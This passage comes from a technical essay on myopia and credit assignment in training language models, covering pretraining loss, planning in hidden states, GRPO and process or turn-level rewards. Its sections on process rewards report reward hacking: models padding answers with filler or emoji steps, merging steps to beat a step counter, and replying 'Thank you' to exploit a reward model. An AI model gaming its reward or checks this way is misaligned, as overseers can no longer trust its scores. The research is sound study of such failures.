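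One objection is that a model could also lower its loss by persuading people to train it on more data with more computing power, so it would seem to have a strong incentive to seek influence. The reply, in an exchange on *I don't think language models will take actions to make future tokens easier to predict*, is that a model's predictions don't affect what it reads next during training, so training can't select for that behavior. A low loss may be the goal of training, but the gradient only reinforces ways of lowering the loss that work during training.

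### How much accuracy do models give up?

The cross terms could matter a lot or hardly at all. Hidden states might help later predictions because training shaped them to do so, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Or the features that best predict the next token might also happen to be useful later, which they call breadcrumbs.

The paper uses myopic training to tell the two apart. This method deletes the cross terms from the gradient. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but training no longer adjusts those states to improve later predictions, so any help they provide comes from breadcrumbs. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one.

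They first built a task on which the gap should be large. At each position $n$ the model reads a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the answer is the current number. When it is on, the answer is a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers, which is hard for a small network to compute all at once. It works better to compute each sine as its number arrives, even though the sine isn't used at that position. At $p = 0.1$, a two-layer transformer with ordinary training reached a loss of 0.016, while one with myopic training reached 0.97. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. At $p = 0.01$, about 90% of the sines are never needed, but the ordinary model still had a much lower loss than the myopic one, 0.096 against 1.10.

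The gap between ordinary and myopic training was small on real language. Wu and colleagues trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions scored 5.33, so breadcrumbs alone provided 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model was better for the first few tokens, where there is little earlier computation to draw on, and then fell behind.

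They also estimated how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model gives up to help predict later tokens. They trained another network purely for next-token prediction while it read its earlier hidden states from a frozen copy of the ordinary model. This network scored 3.26, which suggests that the ordinary model gives up only about 0.02 at each token.

The gap grew with size across Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models started from ordinary pretrained checkpoints, so some of the gap may come from having to unlearn old behavior in a short training run. The essay on myopia reports the same trend in informal experiments with models trained at sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures and warns against relying on the results. Passages of 64 tokens also give computation at early tokens little opportunity to help with later ones. The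 growth with scale is probably real, but 0.12 is not a reliable estimate for a modern model with a long context.

### Looking for plans in hidden states

We can't tell from a loss what a particular model computes on a particular text, so researchers have also looked for plans in the hidden states. Many use rhyming couplets, in which the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first.

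In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to represent the model's internal activity as 30 million features, many of which match a recognizable concept, such as a word or a sound. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made "habit" the more likely ending and changed the words leading up to it. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. When the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

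This surprised Anthropic's researchers, who report that they had guessed Claude was writing word by word without much forethought. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained further after pretraining, so its planning might not come from the per-token loss.

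In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions that had only been pretrained. They averaged a model's hidden states at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the two averages to the hidden state of a single token at the end of a new first line. Without this change, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

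Maar and colleagues checked that the middle of a line led towards its rhyme by deleting the first line and the final word, then having the model fill in that word again. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance. In all 23 models, steering towards a different answer at the end of a question also changed the choice of "a" or "an" before the answer. They conclude that planning is present in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Scores were higher for larger models and for models with further training.

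Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning more strictly. The model must have an internal representation of a later word, and that representation must cause it both to write the word (forward planning) and to write text that leads up to the word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" anyway, so this is probably not backward planning.

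The experiments used Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On sentences like the one about financial records, only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably produced "an" where it was needed, doing so in over 80% of cases, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying those features in the models that had failed made it more likely.

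Couplets gave a weaker result. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, which is respectable given that even the largest rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without steering. But the words the models wrote on the way to the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach than the original words did, so Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning.

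Both groups tested Qwen-3 models, so the difference between their tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line carries any trace of the coming rhyme, and a faint trace is enough to beat chance. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a middle written for one rhyme suits that rhyme better than a middle written for a different one, which is a harder test to pass.

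Steering at the end of the first line might alter a plan, or it might only alter the sound that the model looks up later, when it needs a rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this by copying hidden states from one run into another. For example, if the first line ends in "fright", they replace the hidden state there with one from a run where the line ends in "fear", and the second line becomes "and hoped that someone would appear". This worked in most models. Copying the hidden state at the line break, after the rhyme word, worked in only one of 14 models, Gemma-3-27B. When they replaced the hidden states there at every layer, 67% of Gemma-3-27B's lines took the new rhyme, compared with at most 7% in the other models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters.

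In several of those other models, a probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) could still predict the rhyme at the line break, although the models made almost no use of the information at that position. Most of the models seem to go back to the rhyme word when they need it. This fits the mechanism Hanna and Ameisen traced in Qwen-3, where features that mark the approaching end of a line direct attention back to the end of the previous line. Ma and Rui's copying experiments used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between 67% and 7% is too large for that to matter much.

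How far ahead models plan outside poetry seems to depend on the text. Ma and Rui's probes couldn't predict ordinary text eight tokens ahead any better than word frequencies could, although they could predict rhymes about that far away. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on artificial tasks and measured how much information the computation on the prompt shared with the model's internal state at each later token. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When the task was to find a path through a graph, the shared information stayed high for later steps. On short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, as one would expect from a model working backwards from the goal.

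Prompt states also shared more information with a correct path that the model didn't take than with a wrong one, 7.6 times as much on short paths and 1.45 times as much on long ones. These are correlations, so they don't establish that the model used the information. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained models to predict several tokens at once and found no consistent difference in planning.

The evidence is weaker over whole paragraphs. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at a paragraph break and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from them. Their best method produced text that scored 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph, compared with 0.20 for blind guessing and 0.50 for a model that could see the paragraph's first five tokens. Attempts to reconstruct the outline of a whole document recovered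 the general subject but little detail. In Gemma-2-9B, hidden states just before a paragraph break contained almost no information about the next topic, which could be detected only at the break.

### Testing for steering towards easier text

A model can plan a rhyme and still be consequence-blind, since it may only be predicting how a poet would continue. In 2022, two researchers tried to test GPT-3 models for something closer to steering. They defined a non-myopic model as one that accepts a higher loss on the next token to get a lower loss over several tokens. Their prompts asked the models to choose with equal probability between two answers labeled A and B, one harmless and the other false or abusive. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two letters, which are neutral in themselves.

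Across more than 1,000 prompts, three of four InstructGPT models were noticeably biased against the letter of the toxic answer. OpenAI had made these models by tuning GPT-3 on whole responses, mostly ones that people had rated highly. The original GPT-3 models did not show this bias. The tuned models' choice of letter seemed to take into account the text that would follow it.

The researchers later saw a simpler explanation. The letter is right next to the abuse in the prompt, so a model could have learned to avoid tokens that appear near abuse, without anticipating anything. They planned a follow-up to compare prompts that call for the full answer with prompts that call for only the letter. The prompt alone can also produce the effect if it describes an assistant that never says anything offensive. Any good predictor will then avoid the toxic option, because abuse rarely follows such a description.

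None of this tested directly whether models steer towards easier text, but the researchers suggested a way to do so. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training data, and in one case it is followed by a strange symbol and then an endless run of the letter "a". A model that steers towards easy text should choose the symbol after "this" far more often than once in 10,000, because everything after the symbol is trivial to predict.

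A reader objected to the definition itself, arguing that looking further ahead doesn't change the best prediction. The log loss is a proper loss, which means that reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the loss on the next two tokens is the sum of two losses, each lowest in expectation at the true probabilities for its own token. The best prediction for the next token alone is therefore also part of the best prediction for the pair. In the example with tokens A and B, the best $p$ is 0.4 whether the loss covers only the first token or the whole text.

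The objection holds for a model that can represent the true probabilities. But real models have limited capacity, so the computation they share between positions can improve predictions of later tokens while making the prediction of the next token worse. This is the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues measured. The 2022 definition therefore covers both trading accuracy between positions, which happens because capacity is limited, and steering towards easy text, which this loss does not reward at any capacity.

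### What follows from a per-token loss

A per-token loss doesn't imply that a model won't plan. The open models in these studies mostly plan over a phrase or a line, often weakly. But they are far smaller than the largest models now in use, and most measures of planning increase with model size.

Pretraining on fixed text never rewards a model for changing what comes next, so it gives the model no incentive to gather resources or influence to lower its loss. The model may still write text that pursues them. Even if it ignores the consequences of its predictions, a model predicting ambitious people will predict ambitious actions, and once someone connects it to tools, its predictions become actions. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes text that serves the simulated person's goals from text that serves the model's own. This distinction helps explain the behavior, but it matters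 little to anyone affected by it. A trained model also may not inherit a property of its training objective, as Xu and Hubinger warned about myopic training in general.

The assumption that the text is fixed is also becoming less accurate, because training data increasingly includes text that language models wrote. Within one update the text is still fixed, so the gradient doesn't reward the model for influencing it. But a model that recognizes text from models like itself is partly predicting its own behavior, so the best prediction depends on what it tends to write. The essay leaves open what training does in that case.

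Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be a reason planning develops so slowly. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", it is penalized for that one prediction and then continues from the correct "an". In reinforcement learning on its own responses, it would have to continue from "a", and the reward would depend on how well it recovered.

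## What does one reward for a whole response teach a reasoning model?

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on the models' own responses, usually with an outcome reward. A program compares the final answer with the known one and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trace doesn't affect the reward, so a response can score 1 despite bad reasoning or 0 despite good reasoning.

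### Four attempts at one problem

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same problem, and GRPO scores each one against the others. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, write the score, known as the advantage, as

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

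Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group, and $t$ is the position of a token. The position doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so every token in a response gets the same advantage.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a competition problem and one succeeds.

| Response | Tokens | What happens | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
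| A | 4,000 | Misreads the problem | 0 | −0.58 |
| B | 6,000 | Uses a sound method, then slips in the last line | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 9,000 | Follows a dead end and never leaves it | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 12,000 | Follows the same dead end for 5,000 tokens, starts again and succeeds | 1 | +1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so D's advantage is 0.75/0.433 and the others' is −0.25/0.433.

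Response B is sound until its last line, but training discourages all of it as strongly as it discourages A's misreading. Training also encourages the 5,000 tokens that D wasted as strongly as the fresh start that led to its correct answer. These errors in assigning credit average out only over many groups, as they do with the coding agent's wrong turns.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the rarer result more weight. If three of the four responses had been right, each would have got +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had been right, or all wrong, every response would have got 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the group. This is a serious limitation on hard problems. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with outcome rewards on 1,000 difficult problems, and the model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks went from 24.6% to 24.5%.

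### What the first tokens learn

The first token of response D gets credit for an answer that comes 12,000 tokens later. The distance can be greater in practice. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model trained with GRPO, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025. With no discount, the reward counts in full for even the earliest tokens, so training that is myopic when each response is one step can still credit a token for a result tens of thousands of tokens later in the same response.

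One reward for a whole response can teach a model to check its work. Suppose a model reaches an answer partway through a response, then either states it immediately or writes "wait" and checks it first. Unchecked answers are right 50% of the time and checked ones 70%. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, a model that checks half the time averages 0.6. Responses with a check average 0.1 more than that and the others 0.1 less, so training makes "wait" more likely. If training were myopic per token, "wait" would get no credit, because no reward immediately follows it.

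The same goes for trying a second method, backing out of a dead end or setting a subgoal. Each helps only later in the response, and none requires the model to optimize for anything after the response ends.

Zhang attributes DeepSeek-R1's extended reasoning to GRPO with binary rewards for correct mathematics. More detailed evidence of how such training changes reasoning habits comes from experiments that did more than reward correct answers. In *Beyond Token Length*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. They rewarded correct answers but subtracted a penalty for each paragraph beyond the fewest in any correct response in the group. Another language model then sorted the sentences in the traces by purpose. After training, a smaller share of sentences explored alternatives or checked earlier work, and a larger share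 did calculations or directly advanced the solution.

So a reward for the whole response can train a model to explore less as well as more. The discounting experiment by Yeo and colleagues suggests that the horizon also matters, since their model switched approaches more often and gave up on them sooner when the reward for a correct answer shrank with distance. We can't tell from either experiment how much of a model's backtracking comes from outcome rewards alone, because the models in both had already learned from long reasoning traces.

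### Cutting a trace into steps

Giving every token the same credit is crude. One alternative is a process reward, which scores intermediate steps, but someone has to decide where each step ends because a reasoning trace has no tool replies to mark the boundaries.

The simplest way to split a response into steps is by its layout, and Wu, Cao and colleagues treat each paragraph as a step. To check this, they had a language model count the reasoning steps in 2,000 responses. Its counts had a correlation of 0.661 with the number of paragraphs, which makes paragraphs a fair but far from exact approximation of steps. They also tried splitting at sentences or at words such as "wait" and "however", and merging neighboring paragraphs with similar meanings.

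Other methods ignore the layout. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) ends a segment either after a fixed number of tokens or after a certain number of tokens to which the model had given a low probability. The second rule is based on the idea that the chance of success is more likely to change at uncertain choices. A segment doesn't have to be a complete thought. *HISPO* (2026) places its boundaries using entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It uses the segments to weight and correct the update, but doesn't give each one its own reward.

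Where a response is divided affects the results. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) found that dividing responses at informative decision points worked better than cutting them into six equal parts. Wu, Cao and colleagues found a much larger difference between a penalty per paragraph and a penalty per token. On MATH-500, the original model scored 91.8% with an average of 4,053 tokens. The paragraph penalty cut the average to 1,353 tokens, with accuracy at 92.0%. The token penalty cut it to 598 tokens, but accuracy fell to 64.2%.

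Some of that difference may come from the size of the penalties rather than the unit. The paper reports penalties of 0.01 per paragraph and 0.001 per token. For a paragraph of 50 tokens, the token penalty totals 0.05, five times the paragraph penalty. A smaller token penalty might have done less damage.

A model can also change how many steps a checker counts. Late in training, the model with the paragraph penalty began merging several steps into one paragraph, so Wu, Cao and colleagues stopped training once the responses no longer got shorter. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case, in which one version of the scoring penalized responses with more steps. The model learned to write its whole solution as a single step, so the scorer could no longer judge it piece by piece.

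Process rewards don't always help either. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried splitting responses at sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, with several ways of scoring each piece. None gave a useful signal for any of the three model sizes on either dataset, and even plausible scoring methods suited only one type of problem.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reported more success. Training with only outcome rewards made its models worse at abductive tasks, which require reasoning from observations to an explanation. Basing 20% of the reward on whether the trace matched a correct one was enough to reverse this decline. This experiment had a known correct trace to compare with, which most tasks lack.

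### Summed, minimum and local credit

A score for each step doesn't make training myopic per step. Training still has to combine the scores into a return, and the usual return is a sum. With no discount, step $k$ of a trace with $K$ steps gets

$$G_k = r_k + r_{k+1} + \cdots + r_K$$

so training still adjusts an early step according to how well the later ones score. Cheng and colleagues propose replacing the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's reward, and every step after it gets zero. The third possibility is strictly local credit, $G_k = r_k$. The table applies all three rules to an invented trace.

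| Step | Its own reward | Summed | Minimum | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outlines a plan | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2. Sets up an equation | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3. Makes an algebra mistake | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4. Solves the wrong equation correctly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Only the local rule is myopic per step. The minimum rule penalizes the plan for a mistake made two steps later, so it is not myopic per step.

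The rules differ most when a model pads its response. Suppose it adds ten filler steps that each score 0.4. Under the summed rule, the plan's return rises from 1.3 to 5.3, although the plan is the same and the answer is still wrong. The minimum rule leaves the existing returns unchanged and gives the filler no reward. The local rule also leaves the earlier steps' returns unchanged, but it gives each filler step 0.4. Whether training encourages the filler then depends on the average that the algorithm subtracts.

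*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports an example of padding. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO. They added together the scores that a process reward model, a network trained to score steps, gave to the steps in a response, and added this sum to the reward for a correct answer. The model learned to follow its solutions with extra steps, each just a single word or an emoji. One step that just said "nothing" scored 0.13. A correct answer was worth 5 in their main experiments, so about 40 steps with that score would be worth more than getting the problem right. One response padded in this way received a return of 146.42.

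One of their fixes, Delta, makes the process credit local. It subtracts the next step's score from each step's score and drops the last score, since the outcome reward already covers the final step. If the scores before the last step are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the new rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.8. These add up to 0.9 from the first step onward and 0.7 from the second. Each step's return therefore contains only its own process score, even though the training code still computes a sum. The outcome reward still reaches every step.

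On the MATH benchmark, the model scored 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training with outcome rewards alone. With summed process rewards, it scored 11.2% after the first pass through the data and got worse with later passes. With Delta, it scored 30.7%, so local process credit prevented the drop but added almost nothing to the gain from outcome rewards. Combining Delta with a cap on high scores raised the score slightly, to 31.4%.

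Cheng and colleagues found a similar collapse with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Summing process rewards made training collapse at the 25th update, and by the 80th the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. In an example from training, the summed rule favored steps that talked about the problem and discouraged faulty attempts to solve it, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them.

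With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The paper reports an average of 49.3%, against 48.3% for outcome rewards alone, but the five benchmark scores it lists for the minimum rule average 48.3%. The two methods are therefore best regarded as tied on accuracy, although training with process rewards took about 30% as many updates to reach the same score on MATH-500. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

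The minimum rule only delayed the exploitation. At around the 270th update, the model trained purely on process rewards started replying with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without access to what follows, so it gave these openings high scores.

Under the summed rule, a model can raise its return indefinitely by writing more steps, so a small error in the reward model adds to the return again with every extra step. Outcome rewards, the minimum rule and Delta all limit the total return. The summed rule's long horizon doesn't by itself explain its failures, because outcome rewards and the minimum rule have equally long horizons and neither caused this collapse.

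### Training each step alone

Delta keeps the outcome reward, but Deng and colleagues went further and trained each step in isolation. They split solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 into steps at the numbered headings. In each training example, the model saw the problem and DeepSeek-R1's steps up to some point, reasoned freely, and then wrote the next step. The reward measured how closely the text of that step matched DeepSeek-R1's, and the example ended there. The next example started again from DeepSeek-R1's text, so nothing the model wrote could affect a later step.

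This training is myopic per step, although the private reasoning before each step still gets credit for the step it leads to. It raised the average on the four benchmarks from 24.6% to 27.6%. When Deng and colleagues applied the same similarity reward to whole solutions, the average was 25.9%. Rewarding each step therefore seems to have helped, though the 1.7-point margin isn't large and some of the benchmarks are small. Adding outcome-reward training after the per-step training raised the average to 28.3%.

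The results line up as follows. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the models and benchmarks differ.

| Experiment | Before training | Outcome only | Summed process rewards | Minimum | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 24.9 | 30.6 | 11.2 | not tested | 30.7 (with outcome reward) |
| Cheng and colleagues | 39.5 | 48.3 | about 30 | 49.3 as reported | not tested |
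| Deng and colleagues | 24.6 | 24.5 | not tested | not tested | 27.6 |

The models that Deng and colleagues trained outlined a plan before starting, changed course partway through and checked answers before giving them, particularly after the additional outcome training. They weren't obviously short-sighted. The expert wrote each step as part of a complete solution, so a model that copies the steps can learn some of the expert's planning without ever getting credit for a later result.

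### A score for one step can depend on the future

Many process rewards are partly forecasts of what can follow a step. To label steps for training their reward model, Gao and colleagues had a language model finish the solution eight times from each step, and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* lists several other methods that judge a step by later success. An approval reward is also partly a forecast, made by an overseer.

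*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) scores a step by how much it raises the model's average accuracy. Most steps scored zero, because reaching a correct conclusion often takes several steps together. The paper therefore gives earlier steps a discounted share of later gains, which lengthens the horizon again.

Delta and a progress reward are both differences between the scores of neighboring steps, but they subtract in opposite directions. Delta subtracts the next step's score, so the sum from step $k$ onwards leaves only the score of step $k$. A progress reward subtracts the previous step's score, so the same sum leaves the final score minus the score before step $k$. The sum is therefore local for Delta but depends on the end of the trace for a progress reward.

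### Episodes within a response

In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide a single trace into what they call episodes. A new episode begins where a word like "wait" or "alternatively" interrupts the line of thought. They treat the episodes as a learner's repeated attempts at a problem, each of which can draw on the earlier ones.

To measure progress, they stop the model after an episode, tell it that time is up and make it answer. Suppose it answers correctly 30% of the time after the first episode, 50% after the second, 45% after the third and 80% after the fourth. Progress in the last three episodes is then 20, −5 and 35 percentage points.

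They first used this test on a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On problems where it wrote more than 40 episodes, accuracy often failed to rise from one episode to the next, and sometimes fell. Giving every token equal credit naturally produces this result, because it reinforces an episode that contributes nothing as much as the one that solves the problem.

Their training method adds a bonus for progress to the outcome reward. In the reinforcement-learning version, they cut a trace after a random number of episodes. From that point, the model writes some responses that answer at once and others that continue reasoning, and the algorithm compares them in one group. Continued reasoning scores well only if it does better than answering at once. The average score over five benchmarks rose by 1.4 points for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.2 for another, compared with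 0.5 and 1.1 for ordinary GRPO. The gains are small, but both models had already been trained with reinforcement learning or on traces from a model that had.

Qu and colleagues note that a progress bonus can go to the tokens of the episode that earned it or into a single total at the end, and they say the two options differ in variance. They differ only in variance if each episode also gets credit for the bonuses of later episodes. If an episode gets credit only for its own bonus, the training target changes too, because an exploratory episode earns nothing extra for helping the next one succeed. Qu and colleagues use a single combined reward, so each episode also gets credit for bonuses earned in the others.

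These episodes also lack the usual reset between them, so the model can still read everything it wrote before "wait". An agent that is myopic per episode, in the usual sense of "episode", can therefore be far-sighted across dozens of these episodes.

### A reset that credit crosses

Real resets can occur inside a trace too. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) introduces Delethink, a method for reducing the compute that long reasoning requires, since attention compute grows with the square of the length. The model reasons in chunks of up to 8,000 tokens. At the end of a chunk, Delethink deletes the context and starts a new prompt containing the question and the last 4,000 tokens of reasoning. It also keeps about the first hundred tokens of the trace, in case they contain a plan. The first chunk allows 8,000 new tokens and each of the next four allows 4,000, for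 a total of 24,000.

The reward depends only on the final answer, and every token in every chunk gets the same advantage, even though the context resets between chunks. A model that writes a useful intermediate result near the end of chunk 1 gets credit for it when chunk 5 reaches the right answer, so training teaches the model to write down results that later chunks can use.

Delethink clears the hidden states at each chunk boundary, so no gradient can pass back through them into the previous chunk. Only the text carries over to the next chunk, and the reward trains the model to write text that will help it later. This is nearly the reverse of pretraining, where gradients pass between positions through hidden states but no prediction gets credit for changing the later text.

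On competition mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat one trained with a continuous 24,000-token trace. A model limited to 8,000 tokens in total did 5.5% worse than Delethink, so Delethink's later chunks helped. Chunks of 4,000 tokens worked almost as well as chunks of 8,000. Chunks of 2,000 did worse throughout, though the model still improved with training.

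Part of this ability existed before the training. Aghajohari and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, in chunks without training it to work that way. It solved 161 problems on a graduate-level science benchmark, compared with 159 using a continuous trace. Crosswords were harder, because the model loses any word it has found but not carried forward.

Delethink also makes the number of responses depend on how a response is defined. If a response is everything the model writes before the user sees an answer, the whole trace is one response, and training that is myopic per response gives every chunk full credit for the answer. If a response ends whenever something outside the model replies, each chunk is a response and the trace is an episode of up to five turns. A discount of zero at each reset would then leave the first four chunks of a five-chunk trace with no reward, so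 training would not encourage the model to write notes for the fifth.

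## How far back does reward travel in multi-turn agents?

Delethink's chunks contain only the question and the model's own writing. A turn with a tool or a user adds outside text, such as search results, an error message or an answer to something the model asked. The same command can also get different replies on different attempts.

Outside text also gives early actions a new way to be useful. Within one response, a model can only work out what follows from the information it already has. By searching or asking, it can learn things it couldn't have worked out. A search is useful only if the reply can change what the model does later. All of its value therefore comes in later turns, so training encourages searching only if rewards from those turns count toward the search.

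Tool output and user messages get no credit themselves. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice of keeping this text in the context but leaving it out of the loss. Credit skips over it to the responses that came before.

### Three ways to reward a search

Suppose an agent has three turns to write a program that reads a company's data files, but it doesn't know the file format. After each turn, a checker scores that turn's draft from 0 to 1. The agent can guess the format and start writing, or spend a turn searching the documentation, which scores 0 because it produces no draft. The table shows three invented attempts and how much credit the first turn gets under different schemes.

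| Attempt | Scores by turn | Own reward | Discounted sum, γ = 0.4 | Discounted sum, γ = 0.8 | Shared final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Guess, polish, polish | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| B. Search, write, polish | 0, 0.7, 1.0 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| C. Guess, search, rewrite | 0.4, 0, 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 1.04 | 1.0 |

If each turn gets only its own reward, guessing earns 0.4 and searching earns 0, however good the final program is. This training is myopic per response. A clarifying question to the user would also earn 0.

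When later rewards are discounted, the result depends on γ. The search ranks ahead of attempt A at 0.8 and behind it at 0.4, with the crossover at about 0.72. The sum also gives credit for every decent draft along the way, so even at γ = 1, attempts A and C tie at 1.4, although C's final program scores twice as high.

Sharing the final score among all turns gives full credit to both the search in attempt B and the first guess in attempt C, even though the agent threw that guess away.

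That last error is noise, and it averages out. Suppose the agent searches first in half its attempts and always scores 1.0 when it does. When it guesses first, it continues as in A or C equally often and scores 0.75 on average. Over many attempts, the shared scheme therefore favors searching first. A method that could estimate these averages would teach the same preference from fewer attempts, because it would give the search +0.125 and the guess −0.125 every time, relative to the overall average of 0.875.

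More data doesn't help the own-reward scheme, because the guess scores 0.4 higher in every attempt. Finer credit reduces the noise around an objective, while a shorter horizon changes the objective itself. Papers on agent training often present both as better credit assignment, so it's worth checking whether a method reduces noise or changes the objective.

### Credit for whole turns

GRPO, in its usual form for agents, assigns the same episode reward to every turn. Li and colleagues used it to train small Qwen models on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where a bad move can be irreversible. Training collapsed in three of five setups. They tried removing the division by the standard deviation, dropping the KL penalty and putting more varied problems in each batch, but none of these changes prevented the collapse they studied. They attribute it to the uniform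 credit and to the extra noise that an unpredictable environment adds to GRPO's averages.

Their alternative, Turn-PPO, treats the whole response as the action. A critic makes one prediction per turn, just before the model starts to write. If it predicts a final reward of 0.5 before a search and 0.7 after the results arrive, every token of the search response gets +0.2 (ignoring discounting). Clipping also applies to the whole response. Li and colleagues argue that predicting at every token is harder for a critic, because most transitions add a single token while a few add a whole page of tool output.

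| Average reward | GRPO | PPO, token as action | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The WebShop margins are small enough that they could be noise, but the Sokoban margins are substantial. Turn-PPO worked best with a discount of 0.99 between turns, at which a reward nine turns later keeps 91% of its value. Its horizon is therefore almost the same as GRPO's, so any gain comes from better credit assignment.

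An earlier method, MT-GRPO, adds turn-level credit to GRPO. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that turn-level credit helps, but object that such methods often require tuning the credit weights by hand.

SeeUPO, from Hu and colleagues, also treats a response as one action but needs no critic. It models each turn as a separate agent on a team that shares the final reward. Unusually, it updates the turns in order from last to first. The value of an early search depends on how well the agent uses the results, and an agent that still uses them badly gets no benefit from searching. Because SeeUPO updates the last turn first, the early turns get credit based on improved later behavior.

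The method does this by reweighting. Suppose an attempt scored 0.5 above average. If the update to turn 3 makes the response there 1.2 times as likely, turn 2 gets a credit of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If the update to turn 2 then makes its response 0.9 times as likely, turn 1 gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. All tokens in a response get the same credit.

Hu and colleagues prove that updating turns in reverse order leads to the best overall policy. Their proof assumes that each turn's policy can be adjusted separately, but in practice all turns share one set of weights, so an update for turn 1 also changes turn 3. SeeUPO still did well in experiments on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through code, and the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a test of tool calls. Averaged over both, Qwen3-14B completed 60.8% of tasks with SeeUPO, against 42.4% with GRPO and 39.4% with PPO. For Qwen2.5-14B the figures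 were 53.1%, 40.9% and 42.8%. Reverse order also did better than the other update orders they tried.

None of this shortens the horizon, since every turn still trains on the undiscounted final reward.

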